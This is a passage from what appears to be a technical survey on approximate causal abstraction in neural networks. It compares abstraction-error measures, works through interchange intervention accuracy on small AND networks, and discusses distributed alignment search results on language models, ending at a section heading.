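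A tolerance would give a partition at every level only if the distance were an ultrametric, which means it satisfies $d(x, z) \le \max\big(d(x, y), d(y, z)\big)$, a stronger condition than the triangle inequality. The ordinary difference between probabilities is not an ultrametric. The differences between 0.10 and 0.18 and between 0.18 and 0.26 are both 0.08, but the difference between 0.10 and 0.26 is 0.16. KL divergence doesn't even satisfy the triangle inequality. From 0.10 to 0.18 it is 0.025 and from 0.18 to 0.26 it is 0.018, which add up to 0.043, but from 0.10 directly to 0.26 it is 0.081. A threshold on KL divergence is therefore not transitive, and if $x$ is within one tolerance of $y$ and $y$ is within another of $z$, the divergence from $x$ to $z$ can exceed the sum of the two tolerances.

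Ferns and colleagues use a distance to form cells by choosing some states as seeds and assigning to each seed the states within $\varepsilon$ of it. They note that the result depends on the seeds. With a tolerance of 0.10, going through the eleven activations from lowest to highest gives six cells, while choosing 0.18, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.90 as seeds gives four. But they also prove that, for any choice of seeds, the optimal value of a cell in the reduced process differs from the value of any state in it by at most $2\varepsilon/(c_R(1-\gamma))$.

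One can treat the cells of a coarse causal model the same way. A model that puts all eleven activations in one cell and predicts an effect of 0.50 for each is wrong by up to 0.40. A model that uses the four cells around those seeds and predicts each seed's effect for its whole cell is wrong by at most 0.08. These errors are well defined even if neither model is the uniquely correct way to divide the activations.

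## Approximate causal abstraction: measuring the gap between two models

Beckers and colleagues extend this kind of error from a single variable to a whole causal model. There are several ways to measure how far apart the network and the high-level model end up, and several ways to combine these distances into one number. These choices can change how the same models rank.

### The definitions

Beckers and colleagues begin with two causal models, $M_1$ and $M_2$, that have the same variables and allowed interventions and differ only in their equations. They assume a metric $d$ on states. They also use contexts. A context $u$ is a setting of the outside conditions that the equations take as given, and for a network one can treat the input as the context. Let $M(u, i)$ be the state that model $M$ reaches in context $u$ under intervention $i$. The distance between the models is

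$$d_{\max}(M_1, M_2) = \max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(M_1(u,i),\, M_2(u,i)\big).$$

If this is at most $\alpha$, then $M_1$ is an $\alpha$-approximation of $M_2$, and the two models' predictions are never more than $\alpha$ apart.

Older measures count differences between the models, regardless of their size. The structural Hamming distance counts the pairs of variables for which the two models disagree about a direct causal link. The structural intervention distance, which Peters and Bühlmann introduced, counts the pairs for which forcing one variable gives a different distribution over the other. Suppose that $h_1$ and $h_2$ are each 0 or 1, and that one model computes $y = h_1 + 0.1h_2$ while the other computes $y = h_1$. The Hamming distance is 1, because only the first model has a link from $h_2$ to $y$. If $h_2$ is 1 on some inputs, the intervention distance is 2, because forcing either hidden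 unit can give the two models different distributions over $y$. Neither count would change if the coefficient were 10 instead of 0.1, while $d_{\max}$ would rise from 0.1 to 10. The structural intervention distance also covers only interventions on one variable at a time. If $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 0 unless someone intervenes, then forcing either one alone doesn't distinguish $y = h_1h_2$ from a model in which $y$ is always 0, but forcing both to 1 does.

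A network $L$ and a high-level model $H$ have different variables, so the comparison has to go through the abstraction map $\tau$ and the map $\omega$ between interventions:

$$d_\tau(L, H) = \min_{\tau_U}\; \max_{i,\,u}\; d\big(\tau(L(u,i)),\; H(\tau_U(u), \omega(i))\big).$$

The two arguments of $d$ are the states at the ends of the two routes around the square. Both are high-level states, so $d$ only has to be a metric on those. The maximum is the distance for the intervention and context where the routes end furthest apart. $H$ is a $\tau$-$\alpha$ approximate abstraction of $L$ if $d_\tau(L, H) \le \alpha$. It is an exact abstraction if and only if this holds for $\alpha = 0$, meaning that the routes always end in the same state.

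The minimum is taken over the maps $\tau_U$ that match low-level contexts with high-level ones. Beckers and colleagues use the best match because they don't think this map plays a major role, but it can change the distance. For example, if the low-level output copies a binary context and the high-level output reverses it, the distance is zero because $\tau_U$ can match each context with its opposite. For a network whose inputs have a fixed meaning, it makes more sense to match every input with itself.

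Beckers and colleagues also assume that each variable has finitely many values, which guarantees that the maximum exists. When the small network has $Y = A + 1.1B$ and the coarse equation is $Y = S$, the error is $0.1|B|$, which gives the earlier values of 0.2 and 0.7. If we can set $B$ to any number, which the assumption rules out, this error has no maximum. If $B$ always stays between 0 and 10, the worst-case error is 1.

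### One network, several scores

The network with $y = h_1 + 0.1h_2$ shows how much the method of combining errors matters. Suppose the input determines both hidden units, and $h_2$ is 1 on 20% of inputs. The high-level model has a variable $H$ in place of $h_1$, leaves $h_2$ unmapped, and sets $Y = H$. The distance between two high-level states is the sum of the absolute differences in $H$ and $Y$.

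If we force $h_1$ to 1, the high-level model predicts an output of 1. The network outputs 1 on 80% of inputs and 1.1 on the rest. Forcing $h_1$ to 0 gives the same errors, so the worst-case error is 0.1.

When there is a probability distribution over contexts, Beckers and colleagues average the error over contexts instead of taking the maximum, but still take the worst intervention. In the example, this gives $0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.02$. They also define a score for people who can tolerate small errors but want to know how often large ones occur. It is the probability, again under the worst intervention, that the error is at least some chosen $\beta$. This probability is 0.2 for $\beta = 0.05$ and zero for any $\beta$ above 0.1. It can't exceed the average error divided by $\beta$, which is 0.4 for $\beta = 0.05$.

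Now suppose we may also set $h_2$ to 1. Fixing an unmapped variable does not restrict the high-level state, so $\omega$ maps this intervention to no intervention in the high-level model. That model still computes $Y = H$, but the network's output is 0.1 higher than $Y$ on every input.

| Score | Only $h_1$ may be forced | $h_2$ may also be set to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean error under the worst intervention | 0.02 | 0.1 |
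| Probability of an error of at least 0.05 under the worst intervention | 0.2 | 1 |
| Mean error over equally likely interventions | 0.02 | 0.047 |

The last row averages over interventions as well as contexts, as in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar, 2026). The mean error is 0.02 when $h_1$ is set to 0, 0.02 when $h_1$ is set to 1 and 0.1 when $h_2$ is set to 1, which gives an average of 0.047. This average depends on how often each intervention comes up, so adding interventions on which the model does well can lower it.

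The averages also depend on the input distribution. If $h_2$ were 1 on 60% of inputs, the first mean in the table would triple to 0.06, while the worst case would stay at 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) therefore defines an error that combines results across several environments as well as across interventions.

One can estimate an average error from a sample, but a sample can miss the input with the largest error. With $h_2$ equal to 1 on 20% of inputs, 14 random inputs give a 95% chance of finding at least one such input. If $h_2$ were 1 on only one input in a million, the same chance would require about three million random inputs.

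### Different ways to carry out one intervention

The worst case also includes interventions that nobody would make. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could set the average temperature to 70°F, but heaters don't work that way. Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an intervention distribution, $P(i \mid j)$, which is the probability that someone performing the high-level intervention $j$ does so through the low-level intervention $i$. The error for $j$ is then an average over contexts and low-level interventions, and the model's score is the largest such average over all $j$.

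In the small network with $Y = A + 1.1B$, setting the hidden units to either (10, 2) or (5, 7) forces $S$ to 12. The first setting gives an error of 0.2 and the second gives 0.7. If we use the first setting nine times out of ten and the second otherwise, the average error for this intervention is $0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.25$.

*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (Rischel and Weichwald, 2021) applies the same idea to cholesterol. A model whose only variable is total cholesterol can have a small error if doctors only prescribe diets that have similar effects on LDL and HDL, but its error can be large if they may prescribe any diet.

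One can also sample interventions at either level. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) defines a top-down error and a bottom-up error. For the top-down error, one samples a high-level intervention and then one of the low-level interventions that match it. For the bottom-up error, one samples a low-level intervention directly. If one error is zero, so is the other, but otherwise they can differ.

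An example in *Neural Causal Abstractions* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2024) shows how much these errors can differ. Patients can take either, both or neither of two doses of a cancer drug, and the high-level treatment variable is 1 only if they take both. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and the drug helps only wealthy patients. About 85.3% of patients who choose to take both doses recover, and a high-level model that fits the observed data predicts the same rate when everyone has to take both. The true rate under that intervention is 50%. For the other three combinations of doses, the model correctly predicts 10%. Its worst-case error is therefore 0.353. The top-down error is 0.176 if the two values of the treatment variable are equally likely. The bottom-up error is 0.088 if the four combinations of doses are equally likely, because only one of them counts as treatment.

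*Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2026) defines separate errors for observing a variable and for intervening on it. The drug model's observational error is zero, so no amount of data on patients who choose their own doses would reveal the mistake.

### Four pairs of routes around the square

So far, both routes have started from a low-level intervention and ended at a high-level state. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, also allow routes that go down from the high level to the low level. To go down, one spreads a high-level value evenly over the low-level values in its cell. There are then four combinations of start and end, and each gives a measure:

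| Measure | Start and end | One route | The other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency (IC) | Low to high | Run the network, then abstract the outcome | Abstract the intervention, then run the high-level model |
| Interventional information loss (IIL) | Low to low | Run the network | Abstract the intervention, run the high-level model, then spread the outcome over its cell |
| Interventional superresolution information loss (ISIL) | High to high | Run the high-level model | Spread the intervention over its cell, run the network, then abstract the outcome |
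| Interventional superresolution consistency (ISC) | High to low | Run the high-level model, then spread the outcome | Spread the intervention, then run the network |

We can calculate all four for the network with $y = h_1 + 0.1h_2$. Suppose each intervention sets both hidden units. $H = 0$ corresponds to the cell containing the settings $(h_1, h_2) = (0, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and $H = 1$ to the cell containing $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$. One high-level model keeps the exact output and another rounds it to 0 or 1. Both predict $Y = H$. The scores below are worst cases and compare outcomes by total variation distance.

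| High-level output | IC | IIL | ISIL | ISC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rounded | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With exact outputs, forcing the hidden units to (0, 1) makes the network output 0.1, while the high-level model predicts 0. These are different outcomes, each with probability 1, so IC is 1. For ISIL, we start from $H = 0$ and spread it evenly over (0, 0) and (0, 1). The network then outputs 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, while the high-level model always outputs 0, so the distance between the two output distributions is 0.5. Rounding the network's output makes the high-level model's predictions correct, but IIL is still 0.5 because a rounded output of 1 could come from either 1 or 1.1.

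Zennaro and colleagues prove that IIL is at least as large as IC and ISC, and that both are at least as large as ISIL. The scores in both rows follow this order. ISIL can be small because errors within a cell average out when one spreads an intervention evenly over it. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that an even spread may be physically meaningless, as it would be over different ways of heating a room.

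Which measure to use depends on whether one needs high-level or low-level results. Zennaro and colleagues simulated a laboratory that wants to replace part of a detailed model of smoking and health with a simpler model. They learned one abstraction by minimising IC and another by minimising IIL. With the IC abstraction, the detailed and simple models agreed closely on a high-level health index. For smokers, both gave a probability of 0.797 that the index was 1. With the IIL abstraction, the probabilities were 0.681 and 0.799. But the laboratory also wanted to feed the simple model's results back into the detailed model to predict car accidents, which requires low-level values. The detailed model alone gave smokers an accident probability of 0.766, compared with 0.680 using the IIL abstraction and 0.341 using the IC abstraction.

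It also matters which interventions are used to measure the error, and a larger set isn't always better. In a second simulation, Zennaro and colleagues wanted to predict lung cancer under changes to people's environment. They chose one abstraction to minimize the worst error over all causal interventions, and another to minimize it over only interventions on the direct causes of each outcome. For the three environments, the high-level model gave cancer probabilities of 0.445, 0.555 and 0.655. The detailed model's probabilities, translated through the abstraction chosen on the larger set, were 0.194, 0.271 and 0.438. With the smaller set they were 0.563, 0.730 and 0.807, which is closer in every case. The abstraction chosen on the larger set was a compromise among many interventions, most of which were irrelevant to the task.

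Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022) point out in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models* that IC also has a trivial solution. It is zero for a high-level model with a single variable that has a single value, since both routes can only end there. They propose minimising the sum of the abstraction error and a weighted information loss, which they calculate by mapping the high-level distribution back to the low level and comparing it with the original. Even a useful exact abstraction loses information by this measure. In their example, a model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer has an exact abstraction that drops stress, with an abstraction error of zero and an information loss of about 0.44.

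### Choosing the distance

Zennaro and colleagues, like Rischel and Weichwald, compare outcomes by their Jensen-Shannon distance. This distance is a metric, and it is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To interpret the divergence, suppose a fair coin toss decides which of the two distributions an outcome is drawn from. The divergence is the average amount of information the outcome gives about how the coin landed. In the 2022 paper's smoking example, 12% of non-smokers and 62% of smokers get cancer under intervention. If a high-level model predicts 20% and 70%, the distance is about 0.077 for non-smokers and 0.060 for smokers, although both predictions are eight percentage points too high. The model's error is the larger distance, 0.077.

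Rischel and Weichwald prefer this distance partly because it doesn't require a metric on the values of the high-level variables. They object that choosing a metric would force a researcher who has just invented these variables to decide how important each one is. They add that someone who knows the model's purpose well enough to decide this could skip the comparison and check whether the model leads to good actions, as Kinney and Watson do with expected utility.

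Beckers and colleagues also concede that the main advantage of a metric is that researchers can adjust it to the aspects of the system they care about, and for this reason they think the choice of metric should stay open. They imagine two researchers with the same data on people, one who doesn't care about errors in gender and one who doesn't care about errors in height. Each can give the irrelevant variable a weight of zero, and the two may then disagree about which high-level model is better. However, states that differ only in a zero-weighted variable are at distance zero, so $d$ is no longer a metric, and a score of zero no longer guarantees an exact abstraction.

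Using the Jensen-Shannon distance still involves a judgment about which differences matter, because it treats any two distinct outcomes as equally far apart, like total variation. In the table of four measures, the model with exact outputs has an IC of 1 because it predicts 0 when the network outputs 0.1, and it would have the same IC if the network output 100. Treating all differences equally is reasonable for unordered answers, such as the words a language model might produce next, but not for quantities.

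The objection is strongest for internal variables. A network's output usually has a use that makes some errors worse than others, but a variable like $S$ has no natural unit, and measuring it in thousandths would multiply its share of the error by 1,000. Scoring only the output, as interchange intervention accuracy does, avoids this problem, but then errors in the internal variables count only if they affect the output.

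We also have to decide whether to compare the models input by input or only by their distributions over all inputs. The earlier network outputs $A \cdot B$, where $B$ is 1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half. Suppose the high-level model keeps $A$ and $Y$, drops $B$, and sets $Y$ to 1 in half of the contexts and −1 in the rest, whatever $A$ is. If we force $A$ to 1 or to −1, both models give each output half of the time, so the Jensen-Shannon distance is zero. But on every input, flipping the sign of $A$ changes the network's output and not the high-level model's, so the high-level model is wrong by 2 for one of the two values of $A$. Its mean error is therefore at least 1 under one of these interventions, however we match the contexts to the inputs.

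Beckers and colleagues state that a mean error of zero is equivalent to equal distributions under every intervention, but in this example the distributions are equal and the mean error is not zero. Rischel and Weichwald describe the metric-based approach as a use of the Kantorovich distance, which Ferns and colleagues used for decision processes. That distance would be zero here because it allows a different matching of contexts for each intervention, whereas $\tau_U$ must be the same for all interventions. For a network, where anyone can rerun the same input under another intervention, there is little reason to discard the input-by-input comparison.

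### What the score keeps of the partition

$\tau$ still has cells when we use an abstraction error, and Xia and Bareinboim construct $\tau$ explicitly from them. In one of their examples, a food scientist replaces the grams of carbohydrate, fat and protein in a dish by its calories, $4C + 9F + 4P$. A dish with 50 grams of carbohydrate alone shares a cell with one that has 50 grams of protein alone, since both have 200 calories.

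The abstract invariance condition requires all values in a cell to have the same effect on the high-level variables downstream. For example, it fails if two dishes in the same cell affect body weight differently. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) deals with abstractions that violate this condition. An abstraction error limits how large the violation can be.

Let $x$ and $x'$ be two low-level settings in the same cell. Let $e(x)$ and $e(x')$ be their effects in the same context, after translation by $\tau$. The high-level model can't distinguish the two settings, so it makes a single prediction $p$ for both. If the worst-case error is at most $\alpha$, the triangle inequality gives

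$$d(e(x), e(x')) \le d(e(x), p) + d(p, e(x')) \le 2\alpha.$$

Effects within a cell therefore differ by at most $2\alpha$, which is the same guarantee a partition gives when all members of a cell must be within $2\alpha$ of each other. The problem with transitivity doesn't arise, because the researcher has already chosen the cells without using $\alpha$, so two settings in different cells may have effects that are closer than $2\alpha$, or even equal.

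A similar bound holds for averages. If the mean error within a cell is $m$, two settings drawn at random from that cell have effects that differ by at most $2m$ on average. KL divergence gives no such bound directly, since it violates the triangle inequality. But Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation distance to $\sqrt{k/2}$ when the KL divergence is $k$. So if every effect in a cell has a divergence of at most $k$ from the prediction, any two of them are within $\sqrt{2k}$ in total variation, which is 0.2 for $k = 0.02$.

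The same inequality also gives a lower bound on the worst-case error. If two effects in a cell are $D$ apart, their distances from any prediction $p$ add up to at least $D$, so at least one of those distances is $D/2$ or more. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the spread of the effects in a cell, whatever high-level equation is chosen. If the effects are single numbers, predicting the midpoint of their range achieves this minimum. For a single cell with all eleven activations, the prediction of 0.50 therefore gives the lowest possible worst-case error.

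For other kinds of effects, the best possible error can exceed $D/2$. It can't exceed $D$, because predicting the effect of any one member of the cell gives an error of at most $D$. Suppose a cell has three activations, each of which makes the network certain of a different answer. The total variation distance between any two of these effects is 1, so $D = 1$. The best single prediction gives each answer a probability of 1/3, and its distance from each of the three effects is 2/3.

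A small spread doesn't guarantee a small error. In the drug example, the three combinations in the "untreated" cell all have the same effect, and the "treated" cell has only one member, so the spread is zero in both. The error of 0.353 comes entirely from a wrong prediction.

Mean squared error separates these two sources. Suppose the effects are numbers and there is a probability distribution over the settings and contexts in a cell. If $\bar{e}$ is the average effect, then

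$$\mathbb{E}\big[(e - p)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(e - \bar{e})^2\big] + (\bar{e} - p)^2.$$

We derive this by writing $e - p$ as $(e - \bar{e}) + (\bar{e} - p)$ and expanding the square. The cross term vanishes because $e - \bar{e}$ averages to zero, leaving the variance of the effects within the cell plus the squared offset of the prediction from their average. For the whole model, we average both parts over the cells, weighted by their probabilities. A better equation can remove the offset, but only a different $\tau$ can reduce the variance. Researchers can therefore use the two parts to decide whether to revise the high-level model's equations or its variables.

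In the network with $y = h_1 + 0.1h_2$, dropping $h_2$ puts outputs of 1 and 1.1 in the cell for $H = 1$, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The cell for $H = 0$ has the same spread, so we can improve the equation by adding a constant:

| High-level equation | Worst-case error | Mean error | Mean squared error | Variance plus squared offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Y = H$ | 0.10 | **0.020** | 0.0020 | 0.0016 + 0.0004 |
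| $Y = H + 0.02$ | 0.08 | 0.032 | **0.0016** | 0.0016 + 0 |
| $Y = H + 0.05$ | **0.05** | 0.050 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 + 0.0009 |

Each of the three equations does best on a different score, shown in bold. Predicting the median effect minimizes the mean error, predicting the average minimizes the mean squared error, and predicting the midpoint minimizes the worst-case error. A reported abstraction error therefore means little unless the score is named, and a model fitted to one score may do poorly on another.

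If the eleven activations are equally likely, a single cell with a prediction of 0.50 has a mean squared error of 0.064, all of it variance. The four cells around the seeds 0.18, 0.42, 0.66 and 0.90 reduce the error to about 0.0041. A small part of this is offset rather than variance, because the last cell's prediction is 0.90 but its two activations, 0.82 and 0.90, average 0.86. Eleven cells with one activation each reduce the error to zero, so the error alone does not determine how many cells a model should have.

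## Interchange intervention accuracy

Computing an abstraction error requires a set of interventions, a way to match them with high-level ones, and a distance between outcomes. For neural networks, researchers often set activations only to values that the network produces on another input, use that input to determine the matching high-level value, and check only whether the final answers agree. The resulting score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, describe as the usual score in causal abstraction.

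### One swap, step by step

Consider again a network that adds three numbers, and a high-level model that adds the first two into a variable $P$ and then adds the third. Someone proposes that a particular group of hidden units holds $P$. This group is the aligned site, and an interchange intervention tests the proposal as follows:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as (4, 2, 8). It outputs 14.
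2. Run it on a source input, such as (3, 5, 1), and save the activations at the aligned site. The output is 9.
3. Run it on the base input again, but overwrite the site with the saved activations and let the later layers compute the output from there.
4. Make the same swap in the high-level model. $P$ is 3 + 5 = 8 on the source input and the third number is still the base's 8, so the model outputs 16.
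5. Compare the two outputs.

If the network outputs 16, the swap counts as a match. An output of 14 would mean the swap made no difference, and an output of 9 would suggest that the site holds the whole sum.

With such swaps, nobody has to say in advance which activations stand for $P = 8$, because the source input and the high-level model together determine what the saved activations are supposed to mean. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) give this as the reason for using them in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*.

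### The formula, and a network that computes AND

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define IIA as the share of swaps that match. Let $L_{b \leftarrow s}$ be the network's output on base $b$ after a swap from source $s$, let $H_{b \leftarrow s}$ be the high-level model's answer after the same swap, and let $\kappa$ turn the network's output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable one. With $N$ possible inputs,

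$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{b,\,s} \mathbf{1}\big[\kappa(L_{b \leftarrow s}) = H_{b \leftarrow s}\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise. If the high-level model has several internal variables, one can average over them too.

Their example is a network with two inputs, each 0 or 1, that should answer "true" only when both are 1:

$$A = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad B = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2, \qquad O = A + B - 1.$$

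The network answers "true" if $O > 0$. On the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), $O$ is 0.05, −0.5, −0.45 and −1, so the network answers all four correctly. The high-level model copies the first input into $V_1$ and the second into $V_2$, and answers "true" if both are 1. In the proposed alignment, $A$ holds $V_1$ and $B$ holds $V_2$.

There are 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two variables to swap, which makes 32 swaps. One of these swaps $A$ with (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source. In the high-level model, $V_1$ becomes 1 and $V_2$ is already 1, so the answer is "true". In the network, $A$ becomes 0.45 and $B$ stays at 0.5, so $O$ is −0.05 and the answer is "false". No input produces these values of $A$ and $B$ together, so the problem did not show up in the four ordinary answers.

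The high-level answer is "true" only if $A$ comes from an input with $x_1 = 1$ and $B$ comes from one with $x_2 = 1$. That leaves four combinations, with these values of $O$:

| | $B$ from (1, 1) | $B$ from (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ from (1, 1) | 0.05, true | 0, false |
| $A$ from (1, 0) | 0, false | −0.05, false |

The network gets one of the four combinations right. Each combination occurs twice among the 32 swaps, because either unit can be the one from the source, so six swaps fail. The other 24 swaps should all give "false", and they do, with $O$ never above −0.4. The IIA is therefore 26/32, or 81.25%.

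Geiger and colleagues use the example to introduce a training method that penalises a network for failed swaps. A single training step on one failed swap raises the IIA to 100% and leaves the four ordinary answers unchanged.

### What a score should be compared with

The 81.25% is less impressive than it seems because only 8 of the 32 swaps should change the network's answer. In the other 24, the high-level model gives the same answer as before the swap, for example because the source and the base have the same value of the variable. The table counts matches separately for these two groups and adds three procedures that ignore the proposed alignment.

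| Procedure | Matches when the answer should change (of 8) | Matches when it should stay the same (of 24) | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the proposed unit | 4 | 22 | 81.25% |
| Swap nothing | 0 | 24 | 75% |
| Swap both units every time | 6 | 18 | 75% |
| Always answer "false" | 4 | 20 | 75% |
| Swap the proposed unit, after the training step | 8 | 24 | 100% |

The proposed alignment gets two more of the 32 swaps right than doing nothing would. It produces the correct change only half of the time, which the single score doesn't show.

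The score therefore depends heavily on the mix of swaps in the test set. If most of them should change nothing, a site with no influence gets a high score. If all of them should change the answer, an overly broad swap, such as one of the whole layer, can do well. It is safer to include both kinds and report them separately. The task specification in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) includes swaps that should leave the answer unchanged. On RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities such as cities, swapping in another city's continent should change the answer to a question about the continent but not the answer to a question about the language.

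### Swapping directions instead of units

The proposal that $A$ holds $V_1$ assumes that a high-level variable occupies whole units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show how this can fail with another AND network. Its hidden units rotate the input by 20 degrees:

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

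This network also classifies all four inputs correctly. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), swapping $h_1$ gives $O = 0.60 + 0.94 - 1.8 = -0.26$, or "false", while the high-level model outputs "true". But if we rotate the hidden layer back by 20 degrees, the new coordinates are $x_1$ and $x_2$. Swapping the first coordinate and then undoing the rotation gives hidden activations of (0.60, 1.28), so $O$ is 0.08 and the output is "true". Over all 32 swaps, the IIA is 93.75% for individual units and 100% for the rotated coordinates.

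For a layer with many units, let $R$ be a matrix whose $k$ rows are perpendicular directions of length 1. A distributed interchange intervention replaces the base activations $h_b$ by

$$h_b + R^\top R\,(h_s - h_b),$$

where $h_s$ are the source activations. This copies the source's position along the $k$ directions and leaves everything perpendicular to them as it was.

Distributed alignment search finds the directions by gradient descent. For each pair of inputs, it performs the swap with the current directions and measures the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the high-level model's answer. It then adjusts the directions to reduce this loss. The network and the high-level model stay fixed, and the researcher still chooses the layer and $k$. The search needs a loss like this because a count of matches doesn't change when the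 directions move slightly, so it provides no useful gradient. Muratore and Mathis describe their version of the loss as a smooth relaxation of IIA.

### Scores on trained networks

The 2023 paper tested the method on the earlier task with two pairs of objects. For a small trained network, the learned directions reached an IIA of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment with whole units, which was the one closest to the learned directions, scored 0.73. A brute-force search over groups of neighbouring units found nothing above 0.60, and chance was 0.50. These scores are for the same swaps used to learn the directions. The method also reached 1.00 on BERT, an early language model, for a high-level model with one variable for negation and one for whether one word entails another. But the directions for entailment split almost perfectly into separate representations of the two words, so the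 network had apparently stored the words instead of their relation.

The paper also includes a control that learns directions for an untrained network with random weights. IIA stayed at chance for small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. With enough random directions to choose from, the search can find some that change the answer as required, and this is even easier with maps more flexible than a rotation. Later in 2023, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca, a much larger language model tuned to follow instructions, using a variant that also learns how many directions to swap.

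Recent scores are more mixed. Pîslar and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers, to add three numbers between 1 and 10. Up to layer 4, each number can be swapped separately with high accuracy, and by layer 11 only the total can. Between those layers, the scores for single numbers and for sums of two numbers are intermediate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a search for the carry in four-digit addition. On held-out problems, the learned swap produced the exact counterfactual answer in 1.6% of cases for one training checkpoint and 12.5% for another.

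The 12.5% here can't be compared with the AND network's 81.25%, because the two scores have different baselines. Every swap of the carry should change a digit of the answer, so an intervention with no effect would score zero here, compared with 75% on the AND network. A score of 12.5% is above that baseline, but it is still poor evidence that the chosen directions hold the carry.

### The threshold that remains at the output

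In the theory of approximate abstraction, $1 - \text{IIA}$ is the mean abstraction error when all swaps are equally likely and the distance between two outcomes is 0 if the answers agree and 1 if they don't. The 2023 paper calls this on-average approximate abstraction. The worst-case error with the same distance would be useless for most trained networks, because it is 1 if even one swap fails. This distance doesn't compare internal variables directly, so Méloux and colleagues warn that even a perfect IIA doesn't certify a causal abstraction in the general sense.

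IIA therefore measures how often the models agree, with each swap counted as either a match or a failure. This creates a sharp boundary like those of the fixed bins, though it doesn't bring back the problem with transitivity, because "gives the same answer" is an exact relation. Four of the six failures in the first AND network have $O$ exactly at the cut-off of 0. Changing the constant in the output equation from −1 to −0.99 would turn all four into matches and raise the IIA from 81.25% to 93.75%, although no output would change by more than 0.01.

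We could instead score the difference in probabilities. Suppose a logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-O})$, converts $O$ into the probability of "true", and the high-level model's answers count as probabilities of 1 and 0. The successful swap with $O = 0.05$ has an error of 0.488, and the failures with $O = 0$ and $O = -0.05$ have errors of 0.500 and 0.512. These errors are nearly equal, as they should be when the outputs are so close.

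This choice can also reverse a ranking. The training step that raised the IIA from 81.25% to 100% slightly increased the mean probability error, from 0.386 to 0.392. It raised the outputs of all 32 swaps, which reduced the error on the eight that should give "true" and increased it on the 24 that should give "false". None of the 24 crossed the cut-off, so the IIA reflected only the improvement. As with the fixed bins, the cut-off makes sense for someone who only reads off the network's answer, but not for someone who samples from its probabilities.

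The two kinds of score can also diverge on trained networks. Asiaee evaluated simplified versions of networks under swaps of varying severity. With mild swaps, scores based on matching answers, KL divergence and squared differences were statistically indistinguishable, all between 0.94 and 0.99. With severe swaps, the matching score was 0.674 and the KL divergence score was 0.578, and their confidence intervals didn't overlap.

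A theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* connects the two. It applies when the high-level model also outputs logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each answer before converting them to probabilities. Let $m$ be the lead of the network's top answer over the runner-up after a swap, and let $D$ be the largest difference between the two models' logits. For any $\epsilon > 0$,

$$P(\text{answers differ}) \le P(m \le 2\epsilon) + P(D > \epsilon).$$

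If no logit differs by more than $\epsilon$, the top answer loses at most $\epsilon$ and the runner-up gains at most $\epsilon$, so the top answer stays the same if its lead was more than $2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, if the lead is 0.2 or less in 5% of swaps and some logit differs by more than 0.1 in 3%, IIA is at least 92%. A high IIA does not bound the logit differences, because the top answers can agree however far apart the logits are.

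Tanyel and Ayvaz document errors that IIA doesn't detect. They measure how far a swap moves the log odds of the source's answer over the base's. Copying the whole final state from the source run moves the log odds exactly as far as replacing the entire input would. In their running example of a small language model reading film reviews, swapping along a single direction learned with cross-entropy moved the log odds three times as far. IIA counts both swaps as matches whenever copying the whole state is enough to change the answer.

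Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole because, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the whole effect. If one direction contributes 3 units and the whole contributes 1, the remaining directions must contribute −2. The learned direction therefore doesn't reproduce what the network does on the source input. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the input, instead of rewarding larger effects.

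A graded score needs a target value. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) scores learned swaps by how much they raise the probability of the source's answer relative to how much they lower the probability of the base's answer, and treats higher values as better. This avoids accuracy's hard cutoff between a match and a mismatch, but it would reward a direction whose effect overshoots the coarse model's prediction. An abstraction error penalises overshooting because it measures the distance from that prediction.

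### Separating the inputs where a hypothesis holds

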